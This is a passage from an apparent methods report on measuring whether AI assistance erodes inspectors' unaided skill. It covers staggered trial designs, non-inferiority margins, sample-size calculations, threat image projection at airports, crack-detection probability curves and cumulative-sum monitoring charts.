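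The aided and unaided parts of the comparison must otherwise be alike. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from AI. An inspectorate would repeat this mistake if it compared unaided exam scores with aided results from ordinary work.

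Wang and Baiocchi fill the same four cells during live work, by staggering both the start and the end of AI use. Four of the groups in a study with five periods would look like this:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Situation in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Never used, AI off |
| Starts in period 3 | Off | Off | On | On | On | Never used before, AI on |
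| Stops in period 3 | On | On | Off | Off | Off | Used before, AI off |
| Always | On | On | On | On | On | Used before, AI on |

The full design adds groups that start or stop using the tool at the other dates, which makes ten schedules for five periods. It measures all four effects at each date after the first. Because it compares groups in the same period, a change in season or workload affects all the groups being compared.

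The design also leaves fewer people in each group. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, where people gradually came to follow the AI more, it estimated the AI's overall benefit more accurately than assigning individual cases only when there were enough decision-makers. It needed more than about 175 when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Few inspectorates have that many. But assigning individual cases gives no straightforward estimate of the skilling effect, however many people take part. An inspectorate that mainly wants to know about deskilling can keep just two groups, "never" and "stops", and test both without the AI.

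### Staggered introduction

Managers who have paid for a tool may refuse to withhold it from half of their staff, but they rarely introduce it everywhere on the same day. If sites receive the tool in random order, the sites still waiting serve as a comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade et al., 2026) describes a trial in nine Brazilian cities. The doctors are general practitioners and others without specialist training in radiology. Every city starts without AI, and groups of sites switch to it at randomly assigned monthly intervals. Data collection began in January 2026, and the researchers expect to publish results by January 2027. They froze the software for the whole trial because the effect of an update partway through would be hard to separate from the effect of longer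 use. They also chose sites that don't share staff.

The trial tests whether AI makes doctors more accurate, but researchers could also use its records to study skill. Once a site has switched, doctors still enter their own reading before the AI's result appears, and the platform stores both. Researchers could compare these first readings with unaided readings from sites that are still waiting to switch.

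However, a doctor who knows that AI will check the image next may read it differently than they would unaided, either hurrying or taking more care to avoid looking foolish. Doctors who always commit to an answer first also keep practising, so finding no decline in their skill would be poor evidence about tools that show their marks from the start.

Once a staggered introduction reaches the last site, there are no unexposed inspectors left to compare with those who have used the AI longest. An inspectorate could delay the tool's introduction at the last sites by a few months, or withdraw the tool from a few randomly chosen inspectors and test them.

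### What can still go wrong

Random assignment protects against differences between the groups at the start, but not against everything that happens afterwards.

People often do better the second time they take a test. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, doctors took one test before a course on AI and another after it. Two groups took the tests in opposite orders, and there was no significant difference between the groups. This is good evidence that neither order was easier, but familiarity could still have raised both groups' scores on the second test. Measuring how much scores rise from familiarity alone requires a control group that takes both tests without the course.

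When researchers use results from ordinary work, a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in skill. Patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors find fewer polyps, made up 26% of the less experienced Norwegian doctors' patients before AI and 15% after its removal. More of the later patients were also returning for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer. Changes in the reasons for examination would by themselves have raised this group's detection rate by nearly three percentage points. This problem is easier for inspectorates to avoid because they can give every inspector the same images or seals, whereas no two doctors examine the same unaltered bowel.

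Staff turnover can completely hide a loss of skill. Suppose 20 inspectors average 80% and the five weakest, who average 68%, leave during the study. The other 15 already averaged 84%, so if each of them loses four points, the group average stays at 80%. Researchers should therefore compare each person's earlier and later scores, and report how many people left each group and what those people had scored. *Effect of a distal attachment cuff on adenoma detection rate*, a colonoscopy trial that did not involve AI, avoided the problem by excluding residents, partly because they moved on often. A study of deskilling that did the same would have stable groups but could not measure the effect on trainees.

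Inspectors also try harder when they know someone is watching. If both groups do so equally, the comparison of their abilities remains fair, but inspectors who are habitually careless at work may search carefully during the test. The test can then show no loss even if they miss more at work. Inspectors in the AI group may also try harder than the others if they know the study is about deskilling and want to protect their reputations. Researchers should give both groups the same instructions and, where possible, also score some unannounced items.

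AI use outside the study makes the groups more alike and so hides an effect. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 American doctors tested two ways of working with AI on diagnosis. More than 90% of each group had used generative AI before. Six doctors, all in the same group, also departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. Inspectors can show a photograph of a weld to a general model on a phone, although specialised detection software is harder to get than a chatbot. A study should record outside use at the start and throughout. Experienced inspectors who have never worked with AI will become harder to find each year.

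### Testing again after a spell of unaided work

Telling a lasting loss of skill from a passing habit requires two unaided tests, one the day after the AI is switched off and another after inspectors have worked without it for a while. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the Polish decline was temporary.

Suppose inspectors who used the AI score 74% on their first day without it, while the comparison group scores 80%. If the AI group scores 80% six weeks later, the decline was temporary. If it still scores only 75%, the inspectors have probably lost some ability. The comparison group has to take the later test too, because by then both groups will be more familiar with the test and may be seeing different work.

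If scores recover after six weeks of unaided work, the work itself may have retrained people. An extra test after a day or two can show whether scores recovered too quickly for relearning to be the cause. Supervisors should not give lessons or extra feedback between the tests, or the study will measure how well retraining works.

A temporary drop in detection rate as large as the Polish one could easily have gone unnoticed in the Norwegian trial, even though its doctors worked unaided for months after the AI was removed. The first 30 colonoscopies by each of the six experienced doctors would give only 180 patients, and a detection rate from so few has a margin of error of more than six percentage points either way.

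When all inspectors already use a tool, an inspectorate can still withdraw it from randomly chosen inspectors at different dates and compare the unaided performance of those who stopped recently with that of those who stopped months ago. If those who stopped months ago do better, working with the AI had probably been holding them back. If the two groups score the same, the inspectors may have lost no skill, or they may have lost skill that months of unaided work did not restore. To tell which, the inspectorate would need scores from before the tool arrived or from similar people who never used it.

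## How many inspectors and test items does a convincing study need?

Suppose five randomly chosen inspectors use an AI tool for a year while five others work without it, and all ten then take an unaided test with 50 targets. Even if the tool has cut its users' hit rate from 80% to 70%, about three-quarters of such studies will find "no significant decline", because inspectors differ too much for ten people to reveal the loss. That finding means only that chance could explain the result, and a large loss might explain it just as well. Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real loss.

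A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that skill is preserved. Before the study, researchers fix the largest loss they will tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. They assume the loss is at least that large unless the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. Suppose two studies each estimate a loss of one point, the first with an interval from −2 to 4 and the second with an interval from −8 to 10. Neither has found a significant decline, but with a margin of five points, only the first has shown that skill is preserved. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial would have failed this test, since its interval included a loss of about five points.

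A study can also find no loss of expertise because it was unable to detect one. The US drug regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), warns that two drugs may look alike because neither worked in that trial. It requires researchers to assess whether their study could have detected a difference, which it calls assay sensitivity. A study of inspectors lacks assay sensitivity if the test is so easy that novices pass it, or if the inspectors given the AI ignored it. Researchers can check the test's difficulty by giving it to some trainees, and can check whether inspectors used the AI from the tool's usage records.

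### Choosing the margin

*Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin for drugs as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for other benefits, such as safety or lower cost. By the same reasoning, a tool that finds many more targets when it is on can justify a wider margin than one that only saves paperwork.

In drug trials, the margin can't exceed the entire effect of the established drug, and the FDA usually expects it to be only a fraction of that effect. For inspectors, the equivalent upper limit is the entire improvement from training and experience. If experts find 80% of targets and newcomers find 60%, a 20-point margin would allow an inspectorate to call expertise preserved when almost all of it had gone. With a five-point margin, inspectors would have to retain at least three-quarters of it.

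Within that limit, the inspectorate can work out what a loss would cost:

extra misses per year = targets per year × share examined without AI × loss in hit rate × share that no later check would catch

Suppose an organization's inspectors examine 100,000 images a year, and one in a thousand contains a target. If the AI is unavailable for a tenth of the work, they examine about ten targets a year without it. If nobody checks the images again later, a drop of five percentage points in their unaided detection rate means an average of one extra miss every two years. That may be tolerable if the target is a flawed component that would fail harmlessly, but not if it is a container of diverted plutonium.

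This average is misleading in verification, because a state may hide things where it knows inspectors work without the tool. The chance of escaping detection is more useful. If an inspector's detection rate falls five points, from 80% to 75%, the chance of missing a single hidden item rises from 20% to 25%. With three hidden items, the chance of missing all of them roughly doubles, from 0.8% to 1.6%, if the inspector finds or misses each one independently.

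The six-point drop in the Polish colonoscopy study was in the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, so it can't be compared directly with a five-point margin on the hit rate. Sánchez puts the relative reduction at about 21%. If the patients were similar, the hit rate fell by the same proportion, which would be about 17 points for an inspector who starts at 80%.

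*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cautions that patients and doctors may care about differences smaller than the margin a trial's designer picked. The people who answer for a missed target should therefore help set the margin, before anyone calculates how many inspectors the study needs. Doubling the margin cuts that number by three-quarters, which creates a strong temptation to call a larger loss acceptable.

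### From 1,005 answers to 36 inspectors

Take an unaided hit rate of 80%, a margin of five points, and two groups of equal size. The number of target items each group must examine, if every answer is independent, is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² / M²

where p is the hit rate and M is the margin. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided α of 0.025, so that if the true loss equals the margin, the study will wrongly declare skill preserved only 2.5% of the time. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of passing if there is no loss at all. The answer is about 1,005 target items per group.

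Twenty inspectors with 50 targets each would supply 1,000 answers, but these would not be independent. A good inspector gets most of the 50 right and a weak one gets fewer, so each new answer from the same person adds less information. Thompson (2020), in *Power and sample size for cluster randomized and stepped wedge trials*, derives the correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

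Here m is the number of items per inspector, and ρ is the within-inspector correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between inspectors. If the average hit rate is 80%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that inspectors' true hit rates have a standard deviation of nine points, so about a third of them are below 71% or above 89%. With 50 items per inspector, the design effect is 3.45, so the study needs 1,005 × 3.45 = 3,467 answers, or about 70 inspectors, in each group.

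The Norwegian doctors' detection rates before AI imply a ρ of about 0.05 for the six experienced doctors and 0.04 for all 13, although some of that variation comes from differences between their patients. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives 1,376 per phase even without clustering, so the plan was large enough only for the two groups combined.

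Testing inspectors before the study reduces the number needed, because it shows who was already good. If scores on this baseline test and the final test have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r², as Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the requirement from 70 inspectors per group to about 36.

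| Margin | No baseline test | Baseline, r = 0.5 | Baseline, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 193 per group | 145 | 99 |
| 5 points | 70 | 52 | 36 |
| 10 points | 18 | 13 | 9 |

It is easy to overestimate r. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 trials that used patient questionnaires, and the average was 0.50. Correlations were lower when more time had passed between measurements. Correlations for tests of skill may differ from those for questionnaires about pain or mood. The 13 Norwegian doctors' rates before and after AI have a correlation of nearly 0.8, but with so few doctors the true figure could be as low as 0.4.

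Chance also limits how high r can be. With a ρ of 0.05, two 50-target tests would correlate at only about 0.72 even if nobody's skill had changed. Lengthening the baseline test to 100 targets raises the limit to 0.78, so it becomes reasonable to hope for an r of 0.7, which would otherwise be close to the maximum.

The saving also depends on the analysis. Researchers should use a regression that adjusts final scores for baseline scores. If they instead subtract baseline scores from final scores, they need 42 inspectors per group rather than 36. When r is below 0.5, subtracting the baseline requires more inspectors than ignoring it.

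All these figures apply only if the AI causes no loss. If it causes a loss of one point, that loss is only four points below the margin, so the study needs 56 inspectors per group instead of 36 to show that the loss is tolerable.

### Why more items cannot replace more inspectors

Without a baseline test, the calculation for a five-point margin reduces to

inspectors per group = 1,005 × (0.05 + 0.95/m)

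Doubling the test from 50 to 100 targets reduces the number of inspectors needed from 70 to 60. With 500 targets the number is 53, and it never falls below 51, however long the test. A longer test measures each inspector more precisely, but it doesn't change the chance that one group happened to contain better inspectors.

Longer tests help more when there is a baseline, because researchers can then correct for differences in the inspectors' starting skill. But people's skills also change by different amounts over a year, with or without AI, so even a perfect measurement of how three inspectors changed would be a poor guide to how a fourth will change.

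Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show the same limit with real data. They planned a larger study using results from five radiologists who had read 114 heart scans made with two imaging methods. They measured performance by the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. To detect a difference of 0.05 in this measure with 80% power, eight readers would need 134 cases and five would need 213. Three readers would not reach that power even with 2,000 cases.

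### Treating both inspectors and items as samples

Their method is called multi-reader, multi-case analysis. US regulators require this type of study before they approve new imaging tests, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. The usual model splits each reader's score into parts:

score = average + effect of the condition + reader's general level + reader's own response to the condition + error

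Part of the error comes from the choice of cases, and inspectors who see the same cases share that part. If a test happens to contain unusually faint cracks, everyone's score falls.

The number of cases needed depends on what researchers want their conclusion to cover. In the heart-scan example with five readers, 213 cases are enough for a conclusion about similar readers and similar cases. The number falls to 166 if the conclusion must cover other readers but only those particular cases, and to 126 if it need only cover those five readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general.

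A deskilling study has to compare different people, which requires more participants. With about 135 cases, the heart-scan study would need 20 readers if each used one imaging method, compared with eight if each used both.

The figure of 36 inspectors per group accounts for the sampling of inspectors but not of test items. If AI use weakens the ability to find faint cracks but not obvious ones, and everyone takes the same 50-target test with few faint cracks, the study will miss the loss however many inspectors take part. It is safer to draw a different set of targets for each inspector from a large bank. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) does this with 32 readers, each assessing 25 patients drawn at random from 195. The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both readers and patients from their data and measuring how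 much the result varied.

Published studies are often less clear about what their sample sizes can show. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used 17 radiologists and 500 cases. It justified those numbers by how precisely they would measure each reader's performance, and by Hillis and Schartz's minimum of four readers. Neither justification establishes how small a change in the group's performance the study could detect.

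When no formula fits the design, researchers can simulate the study. They generate artificial inspectors and items thousands of times, run the planned analysis on each set, and count how often the analysis gives the right answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used simulation to set a target of 340 participants. Its researchers excluded so many people that they had to recruit 551, and they assigned the last 151 to whichever conditions were still short. An inspectorate can't recruit replacements like that, so it should allow for dropouts from the start.

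### A protocol for 80 inspectors

A hypothetical inspectorate has 80 qualified inspectors who search X-ray images of sealed containers for undeclared items. It is about to introduce a tool that marks suspicious areas, and none of the inspectors has used it.

All 80 inspectors take a baseline test. A statistician then randomly assigns 40 to use the tool and 40 to work without it, balancing the groups by baseline score. Inspectors who travel together go into the same group. If partners' skills tend to change together, the study will be slightly less precise than calculated. The group without the tool gets it when the study ends.

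| When | Tool group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Unaided test, 100 targets | Same test |
| Months 1 to 12 | AI on in all ordinary work | AI off |
| Month 6 | Unaided test, 50 targets | Same test |
| First day after month 12 | AI off; unaided test, 50 targets | Same test |
| Following six weeks | AI off | AI off |
| End of the six weeks | Unaided test, 50 targets | Same test |

**Tests.** Each test contains as many harmless images as targets. The bank holds 350 targets with known answers, and the AI misses a third of them. Retired inspectors try the targets to check that the average hit rate is near 80%. Each inspector's images are drawn separately at random for each test, so no test is harder than another on average, and no inspector sees an image twice. Ten trainees also take the baseline test. If they do as well as the inspectors, the test is too easy. After the last unaided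 test, everyone takes a 50-target test with the AI on to measure over-reliance, which the study reports separately.

The inspectorate sets the margin at five points of hit rate because it considers one extra miss every two years tolerable, and it records this decision before the baseline test. Inspectors could keep up their hit rate by flagging almost everything, so the false-positive rate must also not rise by more than five points.

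The main result is the difference in hit rate between the groups on the first day without AI, adjusted for baseline scores, with a 95% confidence interval. The statistician first compares the groups as originally assigned. In a non-inferiority study, however, people who ignore the tool make the groups more alike and the study easier to pass. A second analysis therefore excludes members of the tool group who had the AI on for less than 80% of their images. The inspectorate may claim that skill is preserved only if both analyses support that claim. A third analysis treats both inspectors and images as samples to check whether the result depends on a few unusual images.

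If r is 0.7 and there is no true loss, the study has about an 85% chance of passing, and that chance stays at or above 80% with up to four dropouts in each group. If the true loss is instead one point, the chance of passing is about two in three.

**Mid-study check.** *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) describes a way to revise a trial's size without revealing which group is doing better. The inspectorate can do this at month six by having the statistician calculate r from everyone's scores without knowing who is in which group. If r is only 0.5, the study would need 52 inspectors per group. The inspectorate can't find 24 more, but it could reduce the requirement to about 43 by using the 50 spare targets to double the length of the first test after month 12.

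**Stopping rule.** A second statistician, from outside the inspectorate, compares the groups at month six and withdraws the tool if the whole 95% interval for the loss is above five points. The study must continue even if the results look good, since a loss could still develop in the second half of the year. Stopping only for harm doesn't make a false claim of preservation more likely.

### What each result would justify

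With 40 inspectors per group and an r of 0.7, the interval extends about 3.3 points either side of the estimate.

| Estimated loss | 95% interval | What the inspectorate may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points (a gain) | −8.3 to −1.7 | Unaided skill is better than it would have been without the tool |
| 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | Skill is preserved within the margin, though a smaller loss is possible |
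| 3 points | −0.3 to 6.3 | Nothing either way: the study has shown neither loss nor preservation |
| 6 points | 2.7 to 9.3 | The tool has reduced unaided performance, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 9 points | 5.7 to 12.3 | The tool has reduced unaided performance by more than the margin |

The third row will be the hardest to report honestly, because "no significant decline" would be true but misleading. The inspectorate should publish the interval and repeat the study with a partner. The FDA guidance describes another possible result, an interval such as 0.5 to 4.5, which shows a real loss that is still within the margin. This study is too small to produce that result because its interval is wider than the margin.

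The six-week test helps to distinguish deskilling from a passing habit, and it matters most after a result like those in the last two rows. If that test still shows a gap, the inspectorate should not give the tool to the comparison group until it has found a remedy. A pass applies to qualified inspectors who have used this version of the tool for a year, and does not show that trainees would acquire the skill. Because the result is an average, one or two inspectors may have lost a great deal of skill even when the group passes.

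### With only 15 inspectors

A body with 15 inspectors could assign seven to use the tool and eight to work without it, but with the same tests its interval would extend about 8.5 points either side of its estimate. If it found no difference, it could claim only that a loss of more than about nine points is unlikely. That would still be useful, because it would rule out a fall in hit rate as steep as the Polish one appears to be.

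If all 15 inspectors used the tool and took a test before and after, the interval would narrow to about 4.5 points on either side. The narrower interval is less informative than it looks, because a before-and-after study has no comparison group.

Pooling inspectors from several bodies is the best option. Five bodies with 15 inspectors each would provide 75, just enough for the two groups of 36 needed with a margin of five points. Each body should randomly assign its own staff, so that differences between the bodies don't distort the comparison, and all five need the same tool and test bank. Nuclear inspectorates may find it hard to share images, but they could build a common set of dummy containers.

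Two 50-target tests are a poor way to tell whether a particular inspector has got worse, because the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 16 points. With 200 targets before and 200 after, spread over several sessions, the margin is about eight points. If the body tests all 15 inspectors this way and none has changed, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a statistically significant decline, so it should retest anyone who does before drawing a conclusion.

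A small body may also care only about the 15 people it employs. It can then treat them as the whole population instead of a sample, as in the version of the heart-scan study that needed 126 cases instead of 213. The conclusion would not cover anyone it hires later.

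## Can skill be checked during ordinary inspection work?

A year-long trial with 80 inspectors can show that one version of a tool left their skill intact. But the developer later updates the software and new inspectors replace experienced ones, so the organisation has to keep measuring. Airports already do this by putting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and aerospace engineers ask inspectors to find cracks of known size. Both methods score inspectors together with their equipment, so they must be changed to measure what an inspector could do without the AI.

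### Fictional weapons in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) occasionally merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Each fictional threat is a seeded item, a test item with a known answer that appears unannounced during ordinary work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), the European rulebook on aviation security, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires the threats to appear in varying positions and without warning. Afterwards, the system displays a message that the screener caught a fictional threat, missed one, or flagged a bag to which the system had added nothing. Each screener logs in under their own identifier, and the system must be able to keep their results for at least 12 months.

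*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether TIP scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. It compared screeners' scores, drawn from about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher than a colleague's had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%. TIP therefore distinguishes better screeners from worse ones, but it overestimates how many real prohibited items they find, because hit rates were higher on TIP than in the covert tests.

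A single score is still imprecise. Buser and colleagues measured its reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.8 took 159 threats per screener in the first half-year of the data and 324 in the last. More were needed later because the average hit rate had passed 90%, so screeners' scores differed less.

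Hit rates may have risen because screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the stored images, and the data don't show which. An organisation could find out by adding new images every few months and comparing hit rates on new and old ones. If hit rates rise only on the old images, screeners are remembering them.

Some fictional threats also look artificial. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's (2025) *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 83 screeners searched images from their airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for instance because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Buser and colleagues found that about a third of images were unrealistic. The effect on scores was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of fictional threats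 instead of 11.7% if the badly aligned ones had been left out.

TIP, as this airport used it, also records no usable false-positive rate. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system can't distinguish these rejections from mistakes. A screener can therefore raise their score just by flagging more bags. Systems that show complete stored images of bags can avoid this problem, because they can include harmless bags whose contents are known.

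### Separating the screener from the software

Buser and colleagues studied an airport whose machines had no automated explosive detection, so the link they found between TIP scores and real detection applies to people searching unaided. When detection software is running, the meaning of a hit depends on when the software analyses the image. If it analyses the bag before the system adds the fictional threat, it won't mark the threat, and the screener sees what looks like a miss by the AI. If it analyses the combined image, it may mark the threat, and then a hit shows little about the screener's own searching.

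The problem already existed with the CTX 5000, a checked-baggage scanner on which Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan to test TIP. The scanner raised its own alarms, so screeners mostly had to decide whether a bag that triggered one contained a real threat. A TIP score on that scanner would mostly reflect how well they judged alarms. A TIP system for use with AI should therefore record whether the AI was on and whether it marked the threat, and report results separately for each case.

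| AI during the test | Fictional threat | What the hit rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| On | Marked | Whether the screener accepts a correct mark |
| On | Unmarked | Whether the screener still searches where the AI found nothing |
| Off | Any | Unaided performance |

Data for the middle row will accumulate slowly. Screeners at that airport saw an average of 345 fictional threats each every six months. If the AI marked nine in ten, only about 35 unmarked ones would be left to test whether screeners still search on their own. The airport could get more by hiding some of the AI's marks, but if it hid more than a few, screeners would stop trusting the AI.

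Some checkpoints may soon have nothing to put in that row. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) says that where a checkpoint uses explosive detection equipment, either a screener must view each image of a cabin bag or software for detecting prohibited items must analyse it. If the software does this, screeners must resolve its alarms, but nobody has to look at the other bags. In April 2026 one manufacturer's AI detector gained European certification for such "alarm-only" work, as Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Screeners would never see a fictional knife in a bag that the software had cleared. An airport that wants its screeners to remain able to search whole bags would have to test them separately, and they would no longer practise this at work.

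### Cracks of known size

Inspectors who look for cracks in metal have a different tradition. In a probability-of-detection trial, they examine specimens whose flaws the organisers have already measured, mixed with sound ones, and the organisers record each flaw as found or missed. The standard American guide is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). Analysts then fit a curve of detection against flaw size, often of the form

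ln[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁ ln(a)

where P is the probability of finding a flaw of size a. With b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 2.8, an inspector would find half of all 1 mm cracks, 90% of 2.2 mm cracks and 96% of 3 mm cracks.

The crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time is called a90. Because the trial uses a limited number of specimens, analysts also calculate a more cautious figure, a90/95. According to AFGROW, a reference site on crack growth in aircraft, analysts can be 95% confident that inspectors will detect at least 90% of cracks of that size. Engineers can then plan on the assumption that smaller cracks may still be in the structure. If inspectors lost skill, that assumption would be wrong even though the recorded figure stayed the same.

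A shorter version tests one flaw size. NASA guidance refers to a standard method that requires 29 flawed specimens. An inspector who finds 90% of flaws has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of finding all 29, so a perfect score is good evidence that an inspector finds more than 90%. The test is demanding enough for initial qualification but poor for tracking an inspector's skill over time. An inspector who finds 98% of such flaws would fail it 44% of the time, so a failure wouldn't show whether they had got worse.

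The NASA test certifies a method and a specific inspector together, so once the method includes AI, the organisers need separate curves for the AI, the inspector, and the two together, all from the same specimens. If the joint a90 stays at 2 mm from year to year while the inspector's own rises from 2.2 to 3 mm, the inspector has lost skill, but the joint result doesn't show it. An AI may also miss large cracks that run in an unusual direction or lie next to a weld edge, so the specimens should include flaws that it misses for reasons other than small size, and analysts should examine these separately.

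NASA's treatment of differences between inspectors would suit this purpose well. Prosser (2023) presented a requirement for at least ten inspectors, with a separate a90/95 and false-positive rate for each. The false-positive rate should preferably not exceed 1%. The official flaw size depends on the average and spread of the a90/95 values, so that 90% of inspectors can be expected to meet it. If an AI tool made only two inspectors much worse, the spread would grow and the official flaw size would rise.

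### Switching the AI off, and looking twice

The most direct check is to have inspectors do some of their real work without the AI. Managers should choose these sessions at random and give little notice. The sessions also give inspectors practice, but measuring skill requires adding planted test items, because real targets are far too rare to produce a score.

Inspectors working unaided may miss real targets that the AI would have helped them find. In the earlier example of 100,000 images and 100 targets a year, suppose that inspectors find 86% of targets with the AI and 80% without it. If they do 2% of the work unaided, they examine two targets a year that way and miss an extra 0.12, or one every eight years. If their unaided hit rate has fallen to 74% without anyone noticing, they miss an extra one every four years. An organisation can avoid most of these extra misses by running the AI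 without showing its marks to the inspector and having a colleague check them before the item leaves. For baggage, the colleague would have to do that within seconds.

In blind re-inspection, a second inspector examines a sample of finished work without seeing the first result or the AI's marks. The first inspector's hit rate is roughly the share of the second inspector's finds that the first also found. Matching the finds one by one matters because comparing totals can understate the miss rate. A trial of colonoscopy trainees, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, defined the miss rate as the number of adenomas experts found minus the number trainees found, divided by the experts' number. If an expert finds ten and a trainee finds eight, the miss rate by this definition is 20%. But if the expert had overlooked two of the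 trainee's eight, the trainee missed four of the expert's ten, or 40%.

Re-inspection requires no fake items and works well where targets are common, but it is nearly useless for measuring hit rates where they are rare. In the earlier ceramics example, a batch of 10,000 parts has ten defects and the inspector misses two. A second inspector who re-examined 500 random parts from each batch, and also found 80% of defects, would find one missed defect every 12 or 13 batches on average. Choosing parts that the AI scored just below its threshold would find more missed defects, but few of those that the AI scored as clearly normal. Both inspectors may also miss the same faint flaws, in which case the estimated hit rate would be too high.

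### A chart that raises an alarm

Regular tests can miss a decline for a long time. Suppose inspectors take a test with 50 targets every three years and must find at least 35 to pass. An inspector whose hit rate has fallen from 80% to 70% will still pass 57% of the time, and if they fail, the decline may have begun almost three years earlier.

A cumulative-sum chart uses each result as it arrives. The one in the Japanese colonoscopy study went up when doctors did well. Charts that watch for decline usually go up after a miss, and never fall below zero, so that a good year can't offset a bad month. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the rule:

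new score = max(0, old score + W)

To detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, W is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 after a miss and ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 after a hit. A miss therefore counts about three times as much as a hit, and a simpler chart can add 3 for a miss and subtract 1 for a hit. Here are ten seeded items, three of which the inspector missed:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
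|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

When the score is above zero, it falls by an average of 0.2 per item if the inspector finds 80% of targets and rises by 0.2 if they find 70%. The organisation picks a limit at which the chart raises an alarm. A low limit detects a decline sooner but produces more false alarms:

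| Alarm limit | Average items to a false alarm (hit rate still 80%) | Average items to a true alarm (hit rate now 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 555 | 70 |
| 25 | 1,240 | 93 |
| 30 | 2,650 | 118 |

It takes roughly 70 to 120 seeded items to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. A one-off test would need about 110 items for an 80% chance of detecting the same fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener would see 118 fictional threats in about two months. With the limit at 30, each screener would trigger a false alarm about once in four years, so an airport with 450 screeners would have ten a month. An alarm should therefore lead to a longer test, not a reprimand. In an inspectorate that gives each inspector one seeded item a week, 118 items would take more than two years. Combining the results of 80 inspectors in one chart would reveal a general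 decline within two weeks, but not a decline in two or three people.

The chart also depends on knowing the inspector's normal level. Someone who has always found 76% of targets would trigger many more false alarms on a chart designed for 80%. A baseline test with 100 targets has a margin of error of about eight points, so it can't reliably distinguish 76% from 80%. The chart's design can also change the result. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, one surgeon's operating times never crossed the limit on one version of the chart but crossed it four times on another, first at the 52nd operation.

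To monitor unaided skill, the organisation should chart only items from sessions with the AI off. If those sessions make up a tenth of the work and contain seeded items at the usual rate, the two months at the airport become 20 months. The organisation can put more seeded items into those sessions, as long as it keeps the rate the same in each one.

### What the rules require

European aviation has the most detailed requirements for these checks. Under the British version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who operate X-ray equipment must requalify at least every three years. Their employer must evaluate each screener's performance every six months, tell them the result and use it to plan training. Screeners also need six hours of image training and testing every six months. On-the-job TIP can replace this if its library has at least 6,000 images and the screener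 spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment.

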